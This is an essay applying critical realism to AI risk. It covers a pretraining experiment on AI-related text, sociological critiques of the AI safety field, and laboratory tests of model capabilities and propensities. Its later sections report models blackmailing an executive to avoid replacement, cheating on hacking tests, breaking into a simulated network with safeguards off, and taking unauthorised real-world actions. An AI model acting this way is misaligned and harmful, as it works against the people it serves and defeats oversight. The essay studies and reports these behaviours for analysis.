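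Holland (2019), in *Enlightened Common Sense II*, uses "scientific intransitivity" only for the independence of the things scientists study from their discovery. He treats it as one instance of existential intransitivity, which applies whenever people deal with something as distinct from their own act of referring to it, even when they make a cup of tea. Holland also quotes Mervyn Hartwig, another interpreter of Bhaskar, who wrote that anything transitive can be seen as "continually passing over into the intransitive". For example, other researchers use a paper on AI safety as material for their own work, and a historian can later study it as a document whose contents no longer depend on anyone's opinion of it.

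Holland objects to another of Hartwig's suggestions, that the transitive dimension includes everything human activity is currently affecting. Holland argues that it would then have to extend beyond science to social processes of every kind. This wider usage would be unhelpful for AI. A model in training would count as transitive because engineers are altering it, and so would a river while engineers were damming it. But changing something does not make it a theory, and people can still be mistaken about what they are changing.

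### One model and its successor

Suppose a company trains a language model, Model A, on text that includes novels about rebellious robots, papers on AI safety and a great deal about cooking and football. Model A depends on this text, but the text does not depend on Model A because people wrote it before the model existed. A safety paper can be a transitive object, which researchers use to produce later papers, but it can also be training material for a model. This makes AI very unlike Bhaskar's first examples, such as mercury, since what chemists write about mercury does not become part of it.

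Causal interdependence is strongest during training. The training text determines how the weights change, and engineers who test the half-trained model may change the text in response, so investigating the model helps to produce it. The engineers also save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, and each checkpoint has definite dispositions. An engineer can misjudge a checkpoint's dispositions, and nothing the team decides later will change what that checkpoint was disposed to do.

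Once training stops and the company stores the weights, commentary no longer affects them. A newspaper article that calls Model A a menace or a toy does not change the weights, but it may still affect what Model A does, because a user may paste it into a prompt or the software around the model may retrieve it from the web. The article is then part of the input, and the weights determine how Model A responds to such input. A person who reads a hostile profile of themselves may change, but Model A's weights are the same after the conversation as before. If the company's software stores notes from the conversation for later use, those notes are further input.

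Ordinary testing does not change fixed weights either. A tester can ask Model A the same question a thousand times, starting afresh each time, whereas someone who takes a survey twice may remember the first time. In this respect a model is easier to study than a person or a society. The score still depends on the tester's choice of questions and instructions. It may also depend on *evaluation awareness*, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested, but Model A either has that ability before the test begins or does not.

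Finally, the company publishes its results, journalists write about them, and all of this goes into the training text for Model B. A description of Model A has become one of the causes of Model B. Suppose the testers were wrong to say that Model A had a habit of deceiving users. If training on such reports gives Model B the habit, the testers' description will fit Model B fairly well, but it will still be false of Model A. Similarly, if people hear on Monday that a sound bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail by Friday, but the bank was still sound on Monday.

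The last stage assumes that text about AI noticeably affects how a model trained on it behaves. This may be false, since such text is a small part of what companies train models on.

### An experiment on the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models on text that differed in what it said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The first learned from about 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), mostly ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, written by other AI models. One of these two models received documents in which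 AIs behaved badly when the stakes were high, and the other received documents in which AIs behaved well and explained why they had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, which drew on articles and similar sources about AI safety, the extra documents described similar situations, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before any further training:

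| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These results count against any claim that a model's dispositions are independent of everything people have said about AI. The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is large, and there was a similar drop on the questions without matching documents, so the model had not merely memorised answers. The evidence that *alarming* text makes models worse is weaker. Extra stories about misaligned AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. The filtered model did better than the unfiltered one, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as alarming discussion, and the researchers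 replaced what it removed with repeated text.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each main type, because each run was expensive. Their error bars include variation from the wording and order of the options, but not from repeating the training. A difference of 6 points could therefore be partly due to chance in training, though a difference of 36 is much harder to explain that way. The questions also measured only which options the models chose. Models of this size could not have carried out most of the plans in the scenarios, so the experiment provides evidence about their tendencies but little about dangerous capabilities.

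Companies usually follow this first stage, called *pretraining*, with *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, and the effect of the favourable documents lasted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. However, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI now also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to correct. When they added such stories only towards the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training. What people say about AI can evidently influence a model, but the direction of the influence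 is hard to predict from the tone of the text.

The experiment also relies on existential intransitivity. Tice and colleagues could not have found that the training text changed the models unless each model already had some disposition to choose one action or the other before they tested it. A critic who welcomes their results as evidence that AI risk talk is self-fulfilling is making a claim about what trained models are disposed to do, and so has already accepted that there are facts about the models for the talk to influence.

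### Dependent and independent at once

The sociologist Anthony King argues in *The impossibility of naturalism* (1999) that Bhaskar treats society as both dependent on individuals and independent of them, and social action as always intentional yet having material features that nobody intends. Bhaskar appealed to *emergence*, the idea that a whole can have properties its parts lack. King regards this as disguised *reification*, which means treating something people do as a thing that exists apart from them. He recommends a fully hermeneutic social theory instead, like that of the philosophers Peter Winch and Hans-Georg Gadamer.

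Bhaskar's defenders can partly answer this by saying that a social structure can depend on people in general without depending on any particular person. English, for example, needs speakers, but it existed before any living speaker was born, and none of them can change its grammar by deciding to. King can reply that this leaves only people, past and present, and what they do, with no need to posit a separate structure. The reply has some force, since Bhaskar himself holds that a social structure exists only through people's activity.

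King's objection has much less force against a trained model. A model depends on the people who wrote its training text and the engineers who trained it, but most of that dependence is in the past. The weights exist as a file, and treating a file as a thing isn't reification. But AI risk also involves social structures, and the objection applies in full to those. Many people believe that competition forces AI companies to move faster than is safe. That competition may be a structure that constrains executives, or it may consist only in what each executive expects the others to do. If it is the second, a change in what they say to one another might be enough to end it.

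A hermeneutic critic can also question the words researchers use to describe a model. It is a fact that a model picked the second option, but calling that option "misaligned" is an interpretation. Tice and colleagues reached it with the help of another AI model, which drew on the AI safety literature to write the questions. That literature was therefore both part of what the models learned from and a source of the standard by which the researchers judged them. This does not undermine the comparison, because the same standard applied to all four models. But someone who rejected the standard could accept all the numbers in the table and still deny that they measured misalignment.

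Ted Benton raised a different problem, about where Bhaskar drew the limits of naturalism. His 1981 paper *Some comments on Roy Bhaskar's 'The Possibility of Naturalism'* describes the general aim of realist work on social science as overcoming the old opposition between positivism and the various dualisms that separate human affairs from nature. Bhaskar's three differences between social and natural structures are in tension with that aim because they seem to restore the separation.

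AI models show how hard the boundary is to draw, because they are human products and yet only the third difference fits them at all well. A model's weights do not exist only through the activities they govern, since they can sit on a disk for years without being run. Nor do they depend on anyone's conception of them, since a technician who mistook the file for photographs would not change what the model could do. The third difference fits better because companies replace their models often, and a disposition found in one may be missing from the next, though an exact copy of the old weights will keep it indefinitely.

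Bhaskar treated factories and books as material objects that are also social. Ehrbar explains that the machines in a factory act on natural objects independently of society, while social relations determine who works them and what happens to the product. The same division applies to AI. The weights and the hardware determine what a model would do with a given input, while the company, its customers and the law determine which inputs it receives and what its outputs can affect. Most accounts of catastrophe involve both the model and its social setting, which depend in different ways on what is said about the model.

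Heikki Patomäki, a critical realist who works on world politics, has called for a more general rethinking of the intransitive dimension. AI provides a separate reason for one, because an object has existential intransitivity only once it exists, and much of the argument about AI risk concerns systems that nobody has built. An unbuilt model has no properties to discover or get wrong. The equipment, training methods, money and institutions that might produce it already exist, so claims about their present powers have an intransitive object. A claim about the future model does not yet have one, and what people say in the meantime may affect whether that model is ever built.

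### How much the revised sense excludes

Bhaskar called existential intransitivity a condition of any investigation, which makes it so general that we learn almost nothing about a particular object by applying it. It applies equally to a model's weights, a rumour about the weights, and Holland's cup of tea. No experiment on AI could show that it fails for AI. Tice and colleagues might have found no effect of training text, or one twice as large, and the principle would still hold. Calling a model intransitive in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it has any dangerous power, or even that it is much like Bhaskar's original examples.

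Some properties seem to be exceptions. If a regulator with the authority to do so classes Model A as high-risk, Model A is high-risk in law because the regulator said so. A defender of Bhaskar can reply that, once the regulator has decided, the legal status is a fact that a lawyer could get wrong. That is correct, but it defends the principle by counting the object as existing only from the decision onward, and a similar move would defend it in almost any case.

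Under this principle, the fact that people's ideas helped to make something does not imply that it is whatever people now take it to be. Suppose a model disables a safety check because its training text contained many stories about rebellious machines. The disposition came from fiction, but the check is still off, and an engineer who dismissed the danger as fiction would be mistaken. Strict constructivists may argue that people can describe the disposition only in terms that some community has made, but they would need a further argument to show that the description determines whether the check is working.

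Causal interdependence is the more informative half of Bhaskar's revision, because it varies from one object to another and researchers can investigate it. There is none between mercury and what people say about it. For a stored set of weights, there is almost none until somebody trains it again. For a series of models, each of which learns partly from what people wrote about earlier ones, there may be a good deal, if the results of Tice and colleagues hold for larger systems. People who ask whether AI is independent of what they say about it may mean either the stored weights or the series. Commentary does not affect the dispositions of a model with fixed weights, which is a much stronger claim than existential intransitivity. The same claim is probably false of "AI" as most people worry about it, a succession of systems still under development, because a company may use this year's warnings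 and reassurances to train next year's model.

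## Studies of how AI risk became a subject

Theories of AI catastrophe were built from existing materials, just as Darwin's theory drew on the work of stock breeders and Malthus's essay on population. Social scientists have studied where the materials for the AI theories came from, who paid for the work and what the resulting literature leaves out. Their findings are evidence, much of it good, about the transitive objects of AI risk. Several of these studies also draw conclusions about AI systems, but those conclusions need a different kind of support.

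### The materials of the theory

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in a paper that *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) dates to 1966. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Grba traces the idea of runaway AI back to John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, developed it into the *technological singularity*, a point at which progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wider public in 2005.

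Good's argument covers what such a machine could do, but not what it would do. Later writers filled this gap with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes. They argued that an AI that always picks the action that best serves some fixed goal will tend to seek money, computing power and not being switched off, because these are useful for almost any goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, turned to formal work of this kind in 2013, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Some writers also draw an analogy with evolution, arguing that natural selection produced intelligent animals that dominate and exploit others, so an intelligent machine may do the same.

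AI risk as a subject was also built from the study of other catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* listed AI with nuclear war and asteroid impacts. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The word "potential" makes the definition broad, and Grba complains that Bostrom's approach puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but without much new technology. The comparison with familiar disasters was still in use in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

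Science fiction supplied much of the imagery of AI risk. Grba draws on the *novum*, the invented thing that makes a story's world different from ours. A novum has to make sense within the story, but it does not have to be possible, so the fact that a scenario is easy to picture is not a good reason to believe it. Fictional origins do not count against a scenario, though, since people wrote stories about travel to the moon long before rockets could get there.

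Most of these materials suggested hypotheses, as Malthus did to Darwin, but are not evidence about any existing AI system. Good's argument comes closest to being an exception because its premises are about machines, so people can dispute it by discussing machines. Thorstad does this when he argues from physical limits. As Bareis and colleagues report, he also argues that research is yielding less for the same effort and that hardware is improving more slowly, so each step of the intelligence explosion might be harder than the last.

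### Donors, institutes and recruits

AI safety, the field that tries to reduce such risks, began with very little money. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 323 events since 2005, when Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford, with almost no grants in the first nine years. Funding grew after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The foundation Open Philanthropy became the main donor, and its yearly spending on technical work rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. By mid-2026, itemised grants from all funders totalled about $764 million.

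The table's early figures give some support to critics who regard the field as a rich donor's project, but the later ones fit that view less well. Governments overtook philanthropists as funders in about 2023, and the British government's AI institute alone accounts for $159 million. Research also did not simply follow funding. Grants for work on AI policy ran ahead of publications, while *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, attracted far more papers than its roughly $1 million in grants would suggest.

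But the table includes only what its compiler managed to collect, with much more detail for recent years, and it omits what AI companies pay their own researchers, who did a good deal of the work on interpretability. Government money does not prove independence either, since officials may have got their ideas from people the donors supported.

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how ideas could spread in this way. They examine four activities that sustain the field: online community-building (forums and careers advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their opening example is a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the debates online and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and, in their spare time, reads safety papers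 on the same forums. Recruitment and research therefore reinforce each other, and the recruits go on to work at companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the related worry that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

These findings are a reason to be careful about treating the number of researchers who agree as evidence. If a hundred researchers learned the argument for AI catastrophe from the same few websites, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred separately formed opinions would be. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that people need to understand this culture to evaluate its members' beliefs. They do not claim that those beliefs are wrong, and a study of careers advice and prizes could not show that.

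### Papers, commentators and manifestos

Bareis and colleagues made the most systematic study of the academic literature. At least two of the three researchers read each paper against a common coding sheet, looking for what it left out as well as what it contained. They found that many authors assume machines will eventually become conscious without explaining how. Many also calculate dates and probabilities, which the reviewers think makes them look more impartial and expert than they are. Leggett, in one of the few papers to discuss economic power, compares uncontrolled AI with the market economy, describing the market as a machine that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

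They also complain that the papers rarely define AGI properly. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, classifies definitions of the term and finds that they involve incompatible values and assumptions. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore be predicting different things.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic futures in the papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. The historian David Brock uses that phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the ones people actually face. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Their search, from September 2024, left out the blogs, books and commentaries in which, they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. They had a good reason for this, since peer review ought to select the better arguments. But such a review can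 show at most that these 81 papers fail to make the danger plausible, which would tell us very little about the danger itself.

Their conclusion is more reasonable as advice about the burden of proof. A regulator who must choose between addressing a documented harm and a conjectured one may want better grounds for the conjecture than these papers offer. The advice holds as long as the regulator has no better evidence elsewhere.

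Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied what prominent commentators told the public. They chose 31 texts, most from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist and 5 as critical of both camps, while the other 3 presented several views. They took the idea of a *mobilising concept*, a term people use to help bring about the future it describes, from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck.

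Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that "AI" has become a concept of this kind. Commentators warn of a threat to "humanity", which obscures how much more AI harms some groups than others. Commentators also describe AI as an agent that acts by itself, so nobody in particular seems responsible for building it. Enthusiasts assume that free competition should drive the technology, while catastrophists want regulation but aim it at extinction and neglect smaller problems. Both insist on speed, which the researchers think favours people who already claim to know what to do, many of them in the industry, over slower democratic decisions. These effects are plausible, but the researchers studied texts, not their readers, so they can show that the language is suited to having such effects but not that it has had them.

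Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also checked the commentators' claims against research on AI. For example, they cite findings that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did much worse on programming problems published after its training, and a study in which language models that had learned "A is B" failed to infer "B is A". Such results were evidence of what those models could do, but a poor guide to later models, which have overcome many of the same limits. The paper's argument doesn't depend much on these results, though. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues accept that AI may pose "very real" challenges, and they mainly criticize the certainty with which both camps describe the future.

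Oldenburg and Papyshev used a much smaller sample of three manifestos. MIRI's *The Problem* warns of extinction, one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and free markets, and the third is the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. They compared how each manifesto describes the future, the social order, the role of science and the scope for human choice. They found that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy the manifesto proposes. MIRI proposes a global "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen proposes unrestrained innovation, and DAIR proposes community control of research.

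MIRI's warning is a conditional prediction, so Oldenburg and Papyshev are not quite right to call it determinism. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics makes the same kind of prediction, and assumes that somebody can act on it. MIRI's warning may be far too confident, but one would have to study AI systems and governments to find out, because an accurate warning could be worded the same way.

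Instead of such manifestos, they recommend that governments catalogue the harms AI actually causes and revise their policies as they learn. They consider the objection that regulators learned about nuclear safety partly from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but that there might be no second chance if an AI system seized power. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. They are right to leave it open, because they could not learn from three manifestos whether people would survive the first really serious failure.

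### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres offer a longer history. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, they coined the acronym in 2023 from the names of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of the first four movements hope, roughly, to transform human beings or the universe through technology. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which aimed to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They also argue that people building AGI talk of "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

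Grba gives some of the evidence for the link with eugenics. Bostrom's 2002 essay listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent ones. In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to a mailing list for extropians, for which he apologised in 2023. This connects a founder of the field with eugenic ideas, but it does not show that most people in the field share them. The thesis does not require that, because it concerns the ideologies that drive the race to build AGI. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the argument, notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

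Ozy Brennan, a critic of the thesis, asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label tells us anything. Torres makes that question harder to answer by arguing, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that AI's boosters and its doomers have common origins. If so, those origins cannot by themselves explain why one person expects paradise and another extinction. They may explain what the two have in common, such as the belief that AGI is possible and would matter more than almost anything else. That would still help to explain the overlap that Marshall noticed between AI's developers and the people warning about it.

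Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols, instead of a single system that is supposed to know everything. This advice rests on an argument about engineering and doesn't depend on eugenics. If the argument is correct, engineers have no adequate way to establish that a fully general system is safe, which is a reason to worry about AGI that many of the people Gebru and Torres criticise would accept.

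Grba covers much of the same ground but is harsher, calling speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". The paper is a critical overview without a defined sample, so readers cannot tell how typical its examples are. Grba also makes an objection about machines themselves, arguing that Bostrom gives no reason to think that software with a predefined goal would work out the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. But the argument from decision theory does not need that premise, because a machine could seek control merely as a means to the goal it already had. Grba is more sympathetic to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known contributors to AI risk talk, who fears that engineers will hand critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate means of control. Grba has much the same worry and thinks that companies are already deploying flawed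 systems just as recklessly.

### Whether attention is misdirected

Several of these writers care more about what talk of catastrophe displaces than about whether catastrophe is possible. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender made this case in a 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of using imaginary dangers to draw regulators' attention away from these real ones.

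Hanna and Bender also call rogue machines a "fantasy", but the harms they list do not support this. Traffic deaths are a good reason to improve the roads, but they are not evidence that there will be no epidemic. Their dismissal of the danger depends on their other claim, that language models have no understanding and cannot reason. They defend that claim largely by attacking opposing research, which they regard as full of hype and impossible to check because OpenAI would not disclose its training data. Secrecy is a fair reason to distrust a company's report, but it does not settle what the company's model can do, which outsiders can investigate by testing it.

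The claim about displacement is easier to defend. Bareis and colleagues point out that public attention is scarce, so attention to one possible future leaves less for other problems. They also show that politicians have taken up the subject. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. California's legislators later passed a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced models, but the governor vetoed it. But Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars who study AI's present harms with influencing the European Union's AI Act, and they say Britain's AI Security Institute works on bias and misuse as well as loss of control.

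None of these studies measures whether attention to catastrophe has reduced attention to anything else. A researcher could try to find out by tracking newspaper coverage, parliamentary time and budgets over several years, without needing a view about the powers of AI systems.

Whether such a shift was a mistake is a separate question. Suppose the researcher found that warnings about extinction had taken up time that a regulator would otherwise have spent on wrongful arrests. Calling this a mistake requires comparing how much harm the regulator could have prevented in each case, which depends partly on how dangerous AI systems are. A critic who claims only that attention is misdirected therefore still assumes something about the machines, though less than one who calls the danger a fantasy. The critic can reply that attention should go where the evidence is, and that the evidence for wrongful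 arrests is much better. That was a strong reply in 2023, when much of the public argument took shape. How strong it is now depends on what people have since learned about the models.

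## Laboratory tests of what models can do and tend to do

Much of what people have learned about AI models since 2023 comes from tests in which a tester gives a model a task, controls the prompt, the software tools and the surrounding computer system, and records what the model does. The results bear directly on the intransitive side of the dispute because they are evidence about the causal powers of particular models. They are easy to misread because showing that a model can do something harmful is different from showing how often it would, and either result may hold only under the conditions of the test.

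### Closing a system around a social product

In *The Possibility of Naturalism*, Bhaskar argued that social scientists cannot run controlled experiments because social structures exist only in open systems, which nobody can close artificially. An economist cannot run last year's economy again with a different interest rate and everything else unchanged. Bhaskar concluded that social scientists have no decisive tests of their theories and must judge them by how well they explain events, not how well they predict them.

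Although a trained model is a social product, testers can come close to holding all its conditions constant, which economists cannot do with an economy. The weights stay the same from run to run, and testers can reset the simulated computer the model works on to the same state before each run. They can then change one sentence of the prompt, run the model another hundred times, and attribute any difference beyond chance to that sentence.

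The closure covers only the model and its simulated surroundings. Nobody can rerun the company that trained the model, or the market the company sells into, so Bhaskar's pessimism still applies to those parts of AI risk.

### Whether it can and how often it does

A *capability* is something a model can do under at least some conditions. A *propensity* is how often it does something under stated conditions. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open the neighbours' doors but a very low propensity to do so. In Bhaskar's terms, a capability is a causal power. A propensity only roughly matches what Bhaskar calls a tendency, because a propensity is a rate of observable acts, while a tendency can operate even when other causes hide its effects.

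One well-documented success is strong evidence that a model has a capability. To show a propensity for harm, testers also need to report how many runs contained no harmful act, because a single harmful act is weak evidence of how the model tends to behave.

Testing what a model can do requires a definition of "can". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. More exactly, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, across a range of tasks, it reliably succeeds in doing X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. The background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing among possible outputs and any software around the model. The model itself is just the weights and the structure that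 connects them.

The condition about what the output is directed at excludes lucky successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57 without adding anything. A tester can discover this by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer if the model is adding. The tester can also reword the question without changing the numbers, which should make no difference. Harding and Sharadin use this pair of checks as a practical test of "trying", without assuming that a model has a will. Such checks matter because models often find other ways to score, and a score obtained that way does not show that the model has the capability being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking capability.

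The definition also explains how a safeguard can leave a capability intact. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The model and filter together cannot do the harmful thing, but the model alone still can. The filter *masks* the model's ability, much as a magnet masks the pull of gravity on an object it holds up.

Philosophers have long known of a problem with definitions of this type. In the 1960s Keith Lehrer imagined someone with such a horror of small red sweets that they could not bring themselves to take one. They would succeed if they tried, yet it seems wrong to say that they can take one. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, tries to explain why this objection is so powerful. A model that refuses a certain kind of request under all conditions raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin's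 procedure discards outputs that are not attempts, so it would discard all the model's responses to those requests and leave the tester with nothing to judge. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks, and suggest examining its internal workings. Further training might also remove the refusals, which matters for safety. Their definition counts the retrained model as a different model, so no verdict on the original would cover it.

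Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge that a behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. They think real understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together may be two such capabilities. This limit matters less for catastrophic risk than for the philosophy of mind, because a model that broke into a bank's computers would have access to them whether or not it understood what a bank is.

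The word "some" in the definition causes more practical trouble, because a model lacks a capability only if no background conditions would bring it out, and nobody can try them all. AISI found in 2026 that letting a model use more computing power in a test changes the capability that the test measures. A model may therefore fail a test only because the tester stopped too early or chose the wrong prompt. Tests can establish that a model has a capability, but they can only make it more or less likely that it lacks one.

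### A network with no planted way in

In December 2026 AISI published strong evidence of a dangerous capability. The institute builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved its newest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. A third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than earlier ranges, and AISI's testers did not plant a weak route into it as they had in those, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which also gives median times and costs for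 the two successful models.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing that, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is unlikely to be lower. AISI also reported that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

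Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The test network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an intruder had already gained a foothold. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

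Switching off the safeguards removed a cause that would otherwise mask the models' power, much as a physics teacher pumps the air out of a tube to show how a feather falls without air resistance. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The test also had no defenders, so it does not show whether the models can avoid detection, as real attackers often must. The setup error gave the two Astra models a head start, and with it they could find their way through a well-secured but unwatched network. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for capabilities in general, but nobody yet knows how often the models would succeed without the head start.

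GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than the other models' success, because AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. The speed of progress is also hard to measure. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute describes Zero Energy as significantly harder but cannot say how much harder.

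A second test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that the company labels Easy, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent in each of these groups. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the hardest group. The newer model was much better at hacking in two quite different tests, which makes it less likely that either result comes from a peculiarity of one test. But GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on one network in the first test and solved no Elite challenges in the second, so neither score can be taken as its overall level of hacking ability.

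AISI kept Zero Energy cut off from the internet throughout. The precaution matters because AI agents can act outside the test. In a July 2026 exercise with open internet access, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

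The best-known study of what models tend to do is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it blackmailed the executive over the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

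In a control condition, the researchers gave the models no specific goal and removed the threat of replacement, and none of the models they tested blackmailed anyone in 100 runs. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the situation. Closure makes this comparison possible, and the result shows why a propensity means little without its conditions. Neither the 96 per cent blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 nor the zero rate in the control describes how the model behaves in general.

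Lynch and colleagues had no evidence of such behaviour in actual use, and they pointed out weaknesses in their design. The scenario left the models few options and placed the useful facts close together, so the models may have used the affair because it was so obviously there to be used. A sceptic can argue from this that the models were completing a thriller plot and had no tendency to protect their goals.

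Harding and Sharadin's checks suggest a way to compare the explanations. If the model is supplying the ending the story seems to call for, burying the affair among hundreds of dull messages should reduce the blackmail, and changing the model's goal should matter less. If it is protecting its goal, the reverse should hold. The answer would affect predictions about other situations, but the executive is threatened under either explanation.

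These models are no longer current, and their rates are a poor guide to newer ones, but the problem persists. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model may score low on a propensity test because it lacks the skill to complete an attack, so a higher rate may mean that a newer model makes more attempts, that more of its attempts succeed, or both. Testers can distinguish these only if they count attempts as well as successes.

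### A narrow lesson with wide effects

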